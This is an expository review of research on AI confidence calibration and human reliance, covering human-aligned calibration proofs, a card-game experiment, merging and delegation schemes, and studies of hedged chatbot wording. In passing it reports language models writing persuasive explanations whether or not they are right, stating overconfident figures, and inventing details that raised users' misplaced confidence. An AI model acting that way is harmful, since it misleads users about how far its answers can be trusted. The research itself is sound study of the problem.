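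People who saw any of these curves ended up closer to the prediction than people who saw none. That makes little sense for the two-peaked curve, which showed that the predicted rent was unlikely. The differences between groups were only marginally significant ($p = 0.07$), so the finding is tentative. If it holds, showing uncertainty may persuade people partly by making the system look more careful, whatever the display shows. McGrath and colleagues call such displays an effective tool for persuasion.

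Other researchers adjust the displayed confidence to account for how people respond to it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) corrects calibrated confidence using prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. People made better decisions with the corrected figures. The paper also reviews a 2022 study in which people decided more accurately when a model appeared more confident than it was.

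Under the log-odds rule, exaggerating an AI's confidence might work because it could offset people giving its evidence too little weight. If they give that evidence a quarter of its proper weight, a system that is 80% sure would have to display 99.6% to have the effect that 80% should have. But users who took that figure at face value, or who had learned to give the system's evidence its full weight, would have almost no doubt about answers that are wrong one time in five.

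## A card game in which two kinds of confidence conflict

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a model's confidence can conflict with a person's own, even when the model's is perfectly calibrated and the person's is a useful guide. In some of these conflicts, anyone who treats more confidence as more reason to act makes avoidable mistakes. Correcting a displayed confidence for the way people read it is therefore not always enough, because even a sensible reader can't always make full use of the true figure.

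### A sensible doctor and a calibrated model

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to test a patient for a disease. She first forms her own confidence that the patient is ill, $h$, and then sees the model's, $b$. Both are probabilities of illness here, not probabilities of being right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that $h$ takes only a few levels, such as low and high, because behavioural studies suggest that people's confidence comes in a few distinct steps. A policy $\pi(h,b)$ is a rule that gives a decision for every pair of confidences: 1 for testing and 0 for not testing. It is monotone if more confidence never makes the doctor less inclined to act:

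$$\pi(h,b)\le\pi(h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'.$$

They consider this a sign of rationality. A doctor who orders the test when both confidences are 70% should also order it when both are 80%.

The proof begins with three levels of confidence on each side, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the four combinations below are equally common.

| Model's confidence | Doctor's confidence | True chance of illness | Best decision |
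|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | low | 0.10 | don't test |
| 0.4 | high | 0.70 | test |
| 0.6 | low | 0.75 | test |
| 0.6 | high | 0.45 | don't test |

The model is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients the model scores at 0.4, 40% are ill (the average of 10% and 70%), and of those it scores at 0.6, 60% are ill (the average of 75% and 45%). The doctor's confidence is also informative, since 42.5% of patients are ill when her confidence is low and 57.5% are ill when it is high.

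If a missed illness and a needless test are equally bad, the best policy follows the last column and is right 72.5% of the time. It isn't monotone, because it orders the test when one confidence is high but not when both are. A doctor with a monotone policy who tests in the two middle rows must also test in the bottom row, where she will be right 45% of the time instead of the 55% she would get by not testing. She is right 70% of the time overall, and no other monotone policy does better. She still gains a lot from the model, since she would be right 57.5% of the time if she followed only her own confidence and 60% if she followed only the model.

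A pattern like this could arise if old scars often made both the doctor and the model confident that a patient was ill. When only one was confident, there would often be a real sign of disease, but when both were, the patient would often just have a scar. The conflict depends on such a link between their evidence. If their evidence were independent among the ill and among the healthy, a confident opinion from one would raise the odds of illness by the same factor whatever the other's opinion was, so the chance of illness could not fall as their confidence rose.

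Better training on the same kind of data would not necessarily help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the conflict can occur even when the model's confidence is the exact probability of illness given everything in its data. The doctor has additional information, such as how the patient described the pain, which divides the patients with a model confidence of 0.6 into groups with different risks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such situations exist, but they do not show how common they are.

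The word "rational" fits a monotone policy poorly, because a doctor who knew the table would have good reason not to follow one. The policy makes sense for someone who has never seen the table and must assume that higher numbers mean higher chances. The coalition analyst who is new to a partner's service is in that position.

### Measuring the conflict

Human-alignment is the property that rules out these conflicts. The model's confidence is perfectly aligned with the person's if the true chance of the outcome never falls when either confidence rises, or both do. The maximum alignment error, or MAE, measures the worst violation. With $Y=1$ for illness,

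$$\mathrm{MAE}=\max_{h\le h',\;b\le b'}\bigl[\Pr(Y=1\mid h,b)-\Pr(Y=1\mid h',b')\bigr].$$

In the example it is 0.30, the drop from 75% to 45% when the doctor's confidence rises from low to high and the model's stays at 0.6.

Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is always optimal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that when alignment is imperfect, the best monotone policy loses at most a multiple of the alignment error, with the multiple depending on the stakes. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the multiple is 2.5. The bound for the example is then 0.75, but the actual loss is 0.025. A violation lowers the score only if it changes which decision is best. If the chances at 0.6 were 69% and 51%, the alignment error would still be 0.19, but the monotone doctor would lose nothing. The alignment error is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as an estimate of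 harm.

To look for such conflicts in practice, they reanalysed 15,063 judgements that 471 people in the United States had made with an AI's help. The four tasks were dating a painting, detecting sarcasm, recognising a city in a photograph, and judging whether someone in a census record earned over $50,000. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. Whatever their initial confidence, they raised it more when the AI was more confident in a positive answer, so on average they behaved as the theory assumes. The alignment error was 0.058 for paintings and 0.298 for incomes. The city task had just one violation, and it was the only task in which people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone.

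This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and the worst-aligned task did not have the largest shortfall. On the income task, people using the AI separated positive from negative cases almost as well as the AI did, with an AUC of 79.9% against 80.0%. On the painting task, alignment was much better, but the gap was larger, at 82.0% against 86.7%. Each task also had only about 32 different items, so one or two unusual census records could produce a violation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because they could not vary the alignment within a single task.

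### The experiment

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people online for a card game. Of these, 302 took part only to supply data for recalibrating the AI. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65. The computer picked one card at random from the whole pile, and participants stated their confidence that it was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point and a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth 12 pence.

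The game was designed so that the AI's confidence was calibrated. For every confidence the AI displayed, one pile had more red cards than that confidence implied and another had fewer by the same number. For example, if the AI displayed 62%, or 40 red cards in 65, the two piles might contain 50 and 30 red cards. Someone who sees a fair sample from each pile will usually see more red cards from the first and be more confident of red, as alignment requires.

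The researchers changed the alignment by biasing the sample. In one group, they pulled the sample towards the AI's confidence. If the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, they gave black cards four times the odds of appearing. If it had fewer, they favoured red cards by the same factor. In another group they did the reverse, which exaggerated the real difference between the piles. The table gives the average number of red cards participants would see in the two example piles, and the alignment error the researchers measured over the whole game.

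| Cards shown | Red cards seen, pile of 50 | Red cards seen, pile of 30 | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 16 | 10 | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 19 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 11 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Biased towards it, with a recalibrated AI | 11 | 15 | 0.12 |

When the sample was biased towards the AI's confidence, participants would see more red cards from the pile that actually contained fewer red cards. So at a given level of AI confidence, the more confident participants felt that a card was red, the less likely it was to be red.

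To reduce the role of luck, the researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority colour of the pile, rather than the colour of the single card drawn. Participants whose first guess was wrong corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups. The evidence ratio for this difference was above 100, which the researchers call decisive. Participants whose first guess was right ended with the right colour slightly less often in those groups, by 1 or 2 percentage points.

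Part of the 15-point difference probably comes from errors that the AI and the participants shared. Suppose the AI's confidence is 46% and the pile has 40 red cards out of 65. Someone in the misaligned group would see only about 7 red cards among their 21 and guess black, and the AI's 46% would seem to confirm that guess. The researchers report that the AI and the participants' first guesses disagreed over a wider range of cases in the better-aligned groups, which gave the AI more chances to correct mistakes. Their design does not separate this effect from the confusion the theory describes.

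Another result complicates the link to the theorem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best monotone policy would have done in each group and found barely any difference between groups, although participants' actual accuracy differed more. The upper limit for a monotone player was thus nearly the same in every group, and alignment mainly affected how close people came to it. This effect may matter more to a designer than the limit itself, but the 2023 theorem does not predict it.

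### Recalibrating against the person's own confidence

Multicalibration, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness, requires a model's confidence to be calibrated both overall and within each of several groups of cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if cases are grouped by the person's own confidence, the model's confidence is also aligned with the person's. In the medical example, the model would replace 60% with 75% when the doctor's confidence is low and with 45% when it is high. It would replace 40% with 10% when the doctor's confidence is low and with 70% when it is high. A doctor who tests whenever the new figure exceeds 50% is right 72.5% of the time.

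The researchers recalibrated the AI for a fourth group, whose cards they also biased towards the AI's original confidence. They sorted earlier rounds into four bands by the player's confidence, then divided each band into five equal-sized bins by the AI's confidence. For each bin, they calculated the average share of red cards in the piles. The AI then showed new participants that share in rounds that fell into the same bin.

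The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses matched the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for an improvement was strong after right first guesses (ratio above 100) but weak after wrong ones (ratio of 2.59). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer bins or more data. But recalibration cannot change the cards people see, so their first impressions remain misleading.

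The method also changes the displayed number into the chance of the outcome given both the model's confidence and the person's, so the person should follow it. A person who weighs it against her own view as if it were independent counts her own evidence twice. A confident doctor who sees 45% may read it as the model's own near-even estimate and order the test anyway, which is the mistake that recalibration should prevent. The theorem guarantees that a good monotone policy exists, but not that people will use it. The display would have to make clear that the figure already includes the doctor's view.

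### From cards to expert work

The game required no expertise, and participants' confidence stayed close to the share of red cards they could see. An expert's confidence also depends on training and temperament. Two radiologists who both say they are "fairly sure" may be right at different rates, so a correction fitted to their pooled judgements could be wrong for each of them.

Fitting a correction to one radiologist would take many records. Four levels of confidence and five bins make 20 combinations, so 50 cases in each would require 1,000 cases. Each record would need to include her confidence, recorded before she saw the model's output, and the correct diagnosis, established later. The researchers' task was easier because they knew the exact contents of every pile. The correction would also go out of date if the model or her own habits changed, so it is poorly suited to the coalition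 analyst.

The instructions may also have influenced the results. The researchers told participants that the AI had access to every card in the pile and that its figures might contain unknown errors. But the AI's confidence was only about as informative as seeing 13 cards, while participants saw 21. People who believe a system has more information than they do may defer to it more readily than a specialist would.

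How often such conflicts arise in expert work is unknown. The researchers had to bias the cards to create a large conflict, and the alignment error was lowest in the unbiased group. That is mildly reassuring, but shuffled cards have no equivalent of the scar that misleads both doctor and model. Specialists often see the same images as the model and also have information it lacks, so the two kinds of confidence could interact in ways nobody designed. A hospital could check for conflicts by recording doctors' confidence and comparing it with outcomes, even if it never recalibrates anything.

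### Learning when to act

With enough experience, a person might learn the right policy even if it isn't monotone. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse how alignment affects the speed of learning. Without alignment, a learner must find the best decision separately for each combination of human and AI confidence. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, there are 40 combinations. Under perfect alignment, each level of human confidence has a single threshold, and acting is best whenever the AI's confidence exceeds it, so the learner has only four thresholds to find.

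They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total benefit lost over $T$ decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $|\mathcal H|$ levels of human confidence and $|\mathcal B|$ levels of AI confidence, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal B|\,T}.$$

Under perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps it to the order of

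$$\sqrt{|\mathcal H|\,T\log T}.$$

The number of AI confidence levels has dropped out, so a more finely graded display no longer makes learning harder.

To test this on real data, the researchers replayed the card game and the four earlier tasks 100 times in random order. An algorithm that looked for thresholds lost less than one that learned every combination separately in all four card groups and three of the four tasks. Alignment was not perfect in any of them, but the threshold method needs only a weaker condition, which is that the chance of the outcome rises with the AI's confidence at each level of human confidence.

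The income task was the exception because it violated even this condition. Its maximum alignment error was 0.673 in the 2026 analysis, compared with 0.298 in the 2023 analysis of the same data. The 2026 analysis sorted both kinds of confidence into finer categories. Because the measure is the worst violation among many estimated probabilities, finer categories make noise more likely to produce a large value.

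In the medical example, assuming alignment can lead to worse decisions. When the doctor's confidence is high, the chance of illness falls from 70% to 45% as the model's confidence rises, so no threshold gives the right decision at both levels of model confidence. A learner who looks only for thresholds would never get more than 70% of decisions right, however many patients she saw. One who learns each combination of confidence levels separately would improve more slowly but eventually reach 72.5%.

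The learners in this study are algorithms that remember every case and learn the correct answer after each decision. People rarely have either advantage. For example, Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that people can observe a treatment's effect only in patients who receive it.

### Merging answers and choosing who decides

A system can merge a person's answer with the model's, or send each case to one of them, instead of showing her the model's confidence and leaving the decision to her. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine both arrangements in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for some way of grouping cases. For a doctor, this means that in each group of patients she distinguishes, the probability of illness she gives matches the actual rate of illness.

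Merging the doctor's verdicts with the model's predictions can destroy her calibration. Suppose that her patients fall into two equally large groups, that 60% of the first and 95% of the second are ill, and that the model cannot tell the groups apart. The software receives only her verdict, "ill" or "healthy". Nalisnick and colleagues assume that she gives each verdict as often as she believes it is true, so she says "ill" for 60% of the first group and 95% of the second. The software's best estimate for every patient she calls ill is then 81%. This is much too high for the first group and too low for the second, although the doctor knew both rates.

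The merged prediction keeps the model's calibration because the software receives the model's full probabilities. In simulations, the calibration error was zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the person and the model had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent.

A more refined method uses a record of how often the person gives each answer when each class is the true one. If $a$ is her answer and $f_y(x)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, the merged probability is

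$$\Pr(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;\Pr(a\mid y)\,f_y(x).$$

This also loses her calibration, since the record averages over her easy and hard cases. The formula double-counts any evidence she shares with the model, because it assumes that her errors are independent of the model's output once the true class is fixed. If the model already gives the exact probabilities, adding the answer of a person who used the same information makes those probabilities less accurate.

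Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on 28,997 human classifications of photographs, varying the model's calibration. The best-calibrated version never gave the best merged predictions. They then used pictures of skin lesions and simulated the human with a second model. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position, better calibration of the image model did improve the merged predictions. A developer therefore can't assume that improving a model's calibration will help the team, unless the person contributes different information from the model.

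Much of this loss could be avoidable, because the software discards how sure the person was. If she can report her confidence accurately, asking for it, as the card game did, would preserve more of what she knows. But even if her confidence and the software's are both calibrated, combining them may not improve accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that any non-trivial rule for combining two predictors' calibrated confidences can sometimes do worse than the less accurate predictor.

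In delegation, software called a rejector assigns each case to the person or the model. In a simple version, the model abstains. The ideal rejector chooses the person whenever her chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence in its top answer, so it must identify the cases in which she is better. The more finely her expertise distinguishes between cases, the more detailed the rejector's information about her must be. Nalisnick and colleagues observe that a rejector with enough of this information might make her unnecessary.

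If the person uses information that the system lacks, the system generally cannot make the ideal choice between the person and the model. Suppose a set of patients look identical in the data and the model is correct for 80% of them. The doctor has known half of them for years and is correct for 95% of that half and 55% of the others, an average of 75%. The rejector cannot distinguish the two halves, so its best option is to send every patient to the model, for an accuracy of 80%. Sending the doctor only the patients she knows well would give 87.5%. More training data cannot close this gap, because the data do not record whom she knows. The gap disappears only when the hidden information never changes which of the two is better. If the doctor were correct for 75% of the patients she knows and 55% of the others, the model would be better for both groups, and sending it every patient would be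 the right choice.

The rejector could ask the doctor how confident she is before assigning each case, but she would then have to examine every patient, so delegation would save her little work. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that merging predictions is more natural when the two sides have very different information. Alternatively, the doctor could choose when to follow the model. If she knows that it is right about 80% of patients like these, she can follow it for those she barely knows, rely on herself for the rest, and reach the 87.5% that the rejector could not.

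## What people infer from a language model's wording

Software needs a model's confidence as a number to merge answers or delegate cases. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets only prose, and has to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

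The researchers used three language models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers worked out each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the internal confidence. The calibration gap is how much worse the readers' confidence is calibrated than the model's own, and the discrimination gap is how much worse it separates right answers from wrong ones:

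$$\text{calibration gap}=\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{reader}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{model}},\qquad \text{discrimination gap}=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{reader}}.$$

The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' was only 0.59 to 0.60. Given one right answer and one wrong one, readers put more confidence in the right one about six times in ten. They were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly due to overconfidence in the case of the exam questions.

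The choice of questions does not seem to explain the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence, which made GPT-3.5 less accurate than usual (55% against 63%). But the selection hardly affected PaLM 2's accuracy, and people who read its answers were no better calibrated.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the explanations convey so little. Developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations, so the models may learn to write convincing text whether or not the answer is right. A model also writes one token at a time, so the text that follows an answer tends to support it. The experiment's prompt encouraged this by including the model's answer and asking for an explanation of it.

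### Certainty and length

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the models for explanations at three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Each question appeared in all nine versions, which were shown to different readers among the 179 participants.

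Readers were much more confident after "I am sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and least confident after "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, with moderate evidence that the two did not differ. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the levels of certainty without regard to the model's confidence, so the wording did not indicate whether an answer was right.

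*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a small study in which 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the reasons as well as the tone. For example, the correct answer to one question was that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to explain why it was unsure of this answer, it made a spurious objection about the direction of motion, and one short version ended by naming a different answer. Some readers may therefore have reacted to bad arguments rather than to the expressed doubt. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no arguments.

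### Matching the wording to the confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", a system could use the phrase when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system by selecting from ratings they had already collected. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only if the model's confidence was 65% or less, of "somewhat sure" explanations only if it was between 65% and 75%, and of "sure" explanations only if it was above 75%.

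| Model | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default text | ECE: readers, matched text | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default text | AUC: readers, matched text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matching narrowed both gaps for all three models. Readers of GPT-4o mini's matched explanations were better calibrated than the model itself, which was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions. Another experiment, with 81 people, gave similar results. In that one, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more certain or less certain.

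The figures for matched text probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to calculate the figures. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, including poor ones, the AUC for readers of GPT-3.5 was 0.65, and the improvement was a little over half of that shown in the table.

The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

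Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of knowledge, and the arithmetic of a four-option question supports that explanation. Suppose a reader correctly believes that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so if she knows nothing about the subject, the model's answer is still her best choice. Better-calibrated trust would help her only if she could look the answer up, ask somebody or leave the question blank, and the experiment allowed none of these.

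### "I'm not sure, but"

People who could look things up benefited when a system expressed doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search assistant. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answers or search the web.

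For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Participant right, assistant right | Participant right, assistant wrong | Participant right overall |
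|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not significant. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, which helps to explain why doubt improved accuracy here and not on the four-option exam questions. People with no assistant did best, and 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. However, the assistant was right only half the time, so this result is weak evidence about how useful a good assistant would be.

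An exploratory analysis suggests that the two kinds of hedge worked differently. When the assistant was wrong, people in the impersonal group got 48% of questions right if its answer was hedged and 33% if it was not. People who saw no hedges also got 33% right, so the impersonal group became more careful only with hedged answers. In the first-person group, the figures were 52% and 44%. These readers were also more careful with unhedged answers, and they said they were less willing to use the assistant.

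Participants' explanations for the hedges fit this difference. People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely than the others to blame the limits of the system (21% against 7%). People who saw "It's not clear" were more likely to think the question was hard or the sources conflicted (52% against 41%). Rapid trust calibration requires doubt about particular answers, which the impersonal hedges seem to have produced. First-person hedges may have done better in this experiment because general distrust makes sense with a system that is wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same distrust could lead people to reject many correct answers.

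Hedges had a far larger effect in a simulated trivia task with no explanations. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases: 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". In the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the medical hedges introduced a fluent paragraph with links to sources, which may have outweighed a few words of doubt.

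Microsoft has since included first-person hedges in its guidance for designers of AI products. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

### What newer models' confidence is worth

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini and the 2023 version of Copilot have long been superseded, and neither experiment seems to have been repeated in published work with the leading models of late 2026. People probably still find long explanations convincing, so the findings about readers may still hold. The models need to be measured again, because a system can match its wording to its confidence only if that confidence is informative about whether its answers are correct.

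*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that models' stated confidence is still too high on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Several models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right, although two scored better than the human tester.

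A model's stated confidence can also be uninformative or misleading on an unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a text by its author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. This is one narrow task, but a user with a different unusual question cannot know whether the model's confidence is just as unreliable there.

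There is some evidence that models contain better information about their own accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical model that uses a network's internal activity to predict how often the network will answer a question correctly. These predictions were well calibrated, but the pattern of activity behind them was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the network's stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to align the two, its stated confidence became better calibrated. Steyvers and colleagues found the same kind of gap between internal confidence and text, and this result suggests that developers could narrow it.

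Users can't easily find out whether developers have done so. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-4 documented how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration, but reports on later models did not do the same.

### Uncertainty at three levels of detail

Some claims in a chatbot's answer may be much more doubtful than others, and a single "I'm not sure" does not show which. Marking the doubtful claims should help readers decide what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where 192 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions like those Kim and colleagues had used. The chatbot's answers came from GPT-4o mini, and again four were wrong.

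All four groups saw the same answers, but three also saw a display of the model's uncertainty. One group saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. The researchers had prompted the model for the percentages in both displays. A third group saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had given it while generating the answer.

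| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Single words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

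People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model significantly more often than people who were shown no uncertainty. Their agreement rose by about six points whether the model was right or wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out and accuracy did not change.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced how often people checked outside sources. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. People who saw either the diagram or the single percentage were also less confident in their own answers.

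Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram itself as a check on the answer. Some said they had not looked further because the system had already summarised the important information. But the same model wrote the answer and supplied the arguments and their percentages, so the diagram was not independent evidence.

Shading words by their probability may cause trouble partly because a word's probability depends on phrasing as well as on the facts. The word "usually" may turn red only because "generally" would have fit equally well, while the name of the wrong drug stays unmarked. Readers who take the unmarked words as confirmed will trust the answer more than they would without the shading. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

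In the interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people held several conflicting ideas of what a chatbot's "confidence" meant, and some switched from one to another during the same conversation. They also did not know where the confidence figures came from, and some noticed that the figures did not always match the quality of the answers. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low".

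The experiment does not show that detail is harmful in general, because the three displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the figures. The researchers wanted to reproduce what current systems would show, so they did not select or correct the uncertainty figures for calibration. Well-calibrated figures for individual claims might work better. With 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed differences in accuracy of less than about ten percentage points.

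### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

The participants in these studies had to give an answer. In ordinary life, people who are unsure can often decline to answer, and well-calibrated doubt should be most useful when they have that option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always leave a question unanswered.

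The six questions concerned small visual details in films, such as which vehicle the character Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model is likely to invent answers about them. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people could ask the live model. In the others, they saw recorded answers, on request at first and automatically in the last experiment. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know".

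| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live model, on request | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded advice, on request | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| On request, with confidence ratings | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with reminders of the payment | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
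| | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, with reminders | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped answering "I don't know" when advice was available, whether or not they had to ask for it. They also gave fewer right answers with advice than without it, so some must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when there was no payment. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), a study of 1,364 people, also reports that participants seemed to become much more confident after seeing a model's answer together with its confidence.

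Payment made people more careful. When offered it, they asked for advice on about 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4, and in the next experiment on 4.5 instead of 5.3. They also gave more right answers, probably because they followed the advice less, since the advice itself was the same. When every question included a reminder of the payment, "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without advice. The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no evidence of this.

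In the last experiment, paid participants given wrong advice answered 14% of questions correctly, declined 7% and got the other 79% wrong. Under the payment rule, that implies an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluent advice lowers people's threshold for answering, but the results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that people trusted the advice too much and kept the same threshold. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%, and paid participants with advice put that chance at 74% on average. Anyone who believed that estimate had good reason to answer, even without a lower threshold. The researchers accept that their data do not settle which mechanism is at work.

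The participants' trust was also understandable. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and many had probably found chatbots reliable on easier subjects. The text gave them little reason for doubt. In one answer, the model gave Monica's vehicle as a "2007 Fiat 500" and added that the car reflected her practical nature, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Invented details like these may raise readers' confidence in the same way that longer explanations did in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

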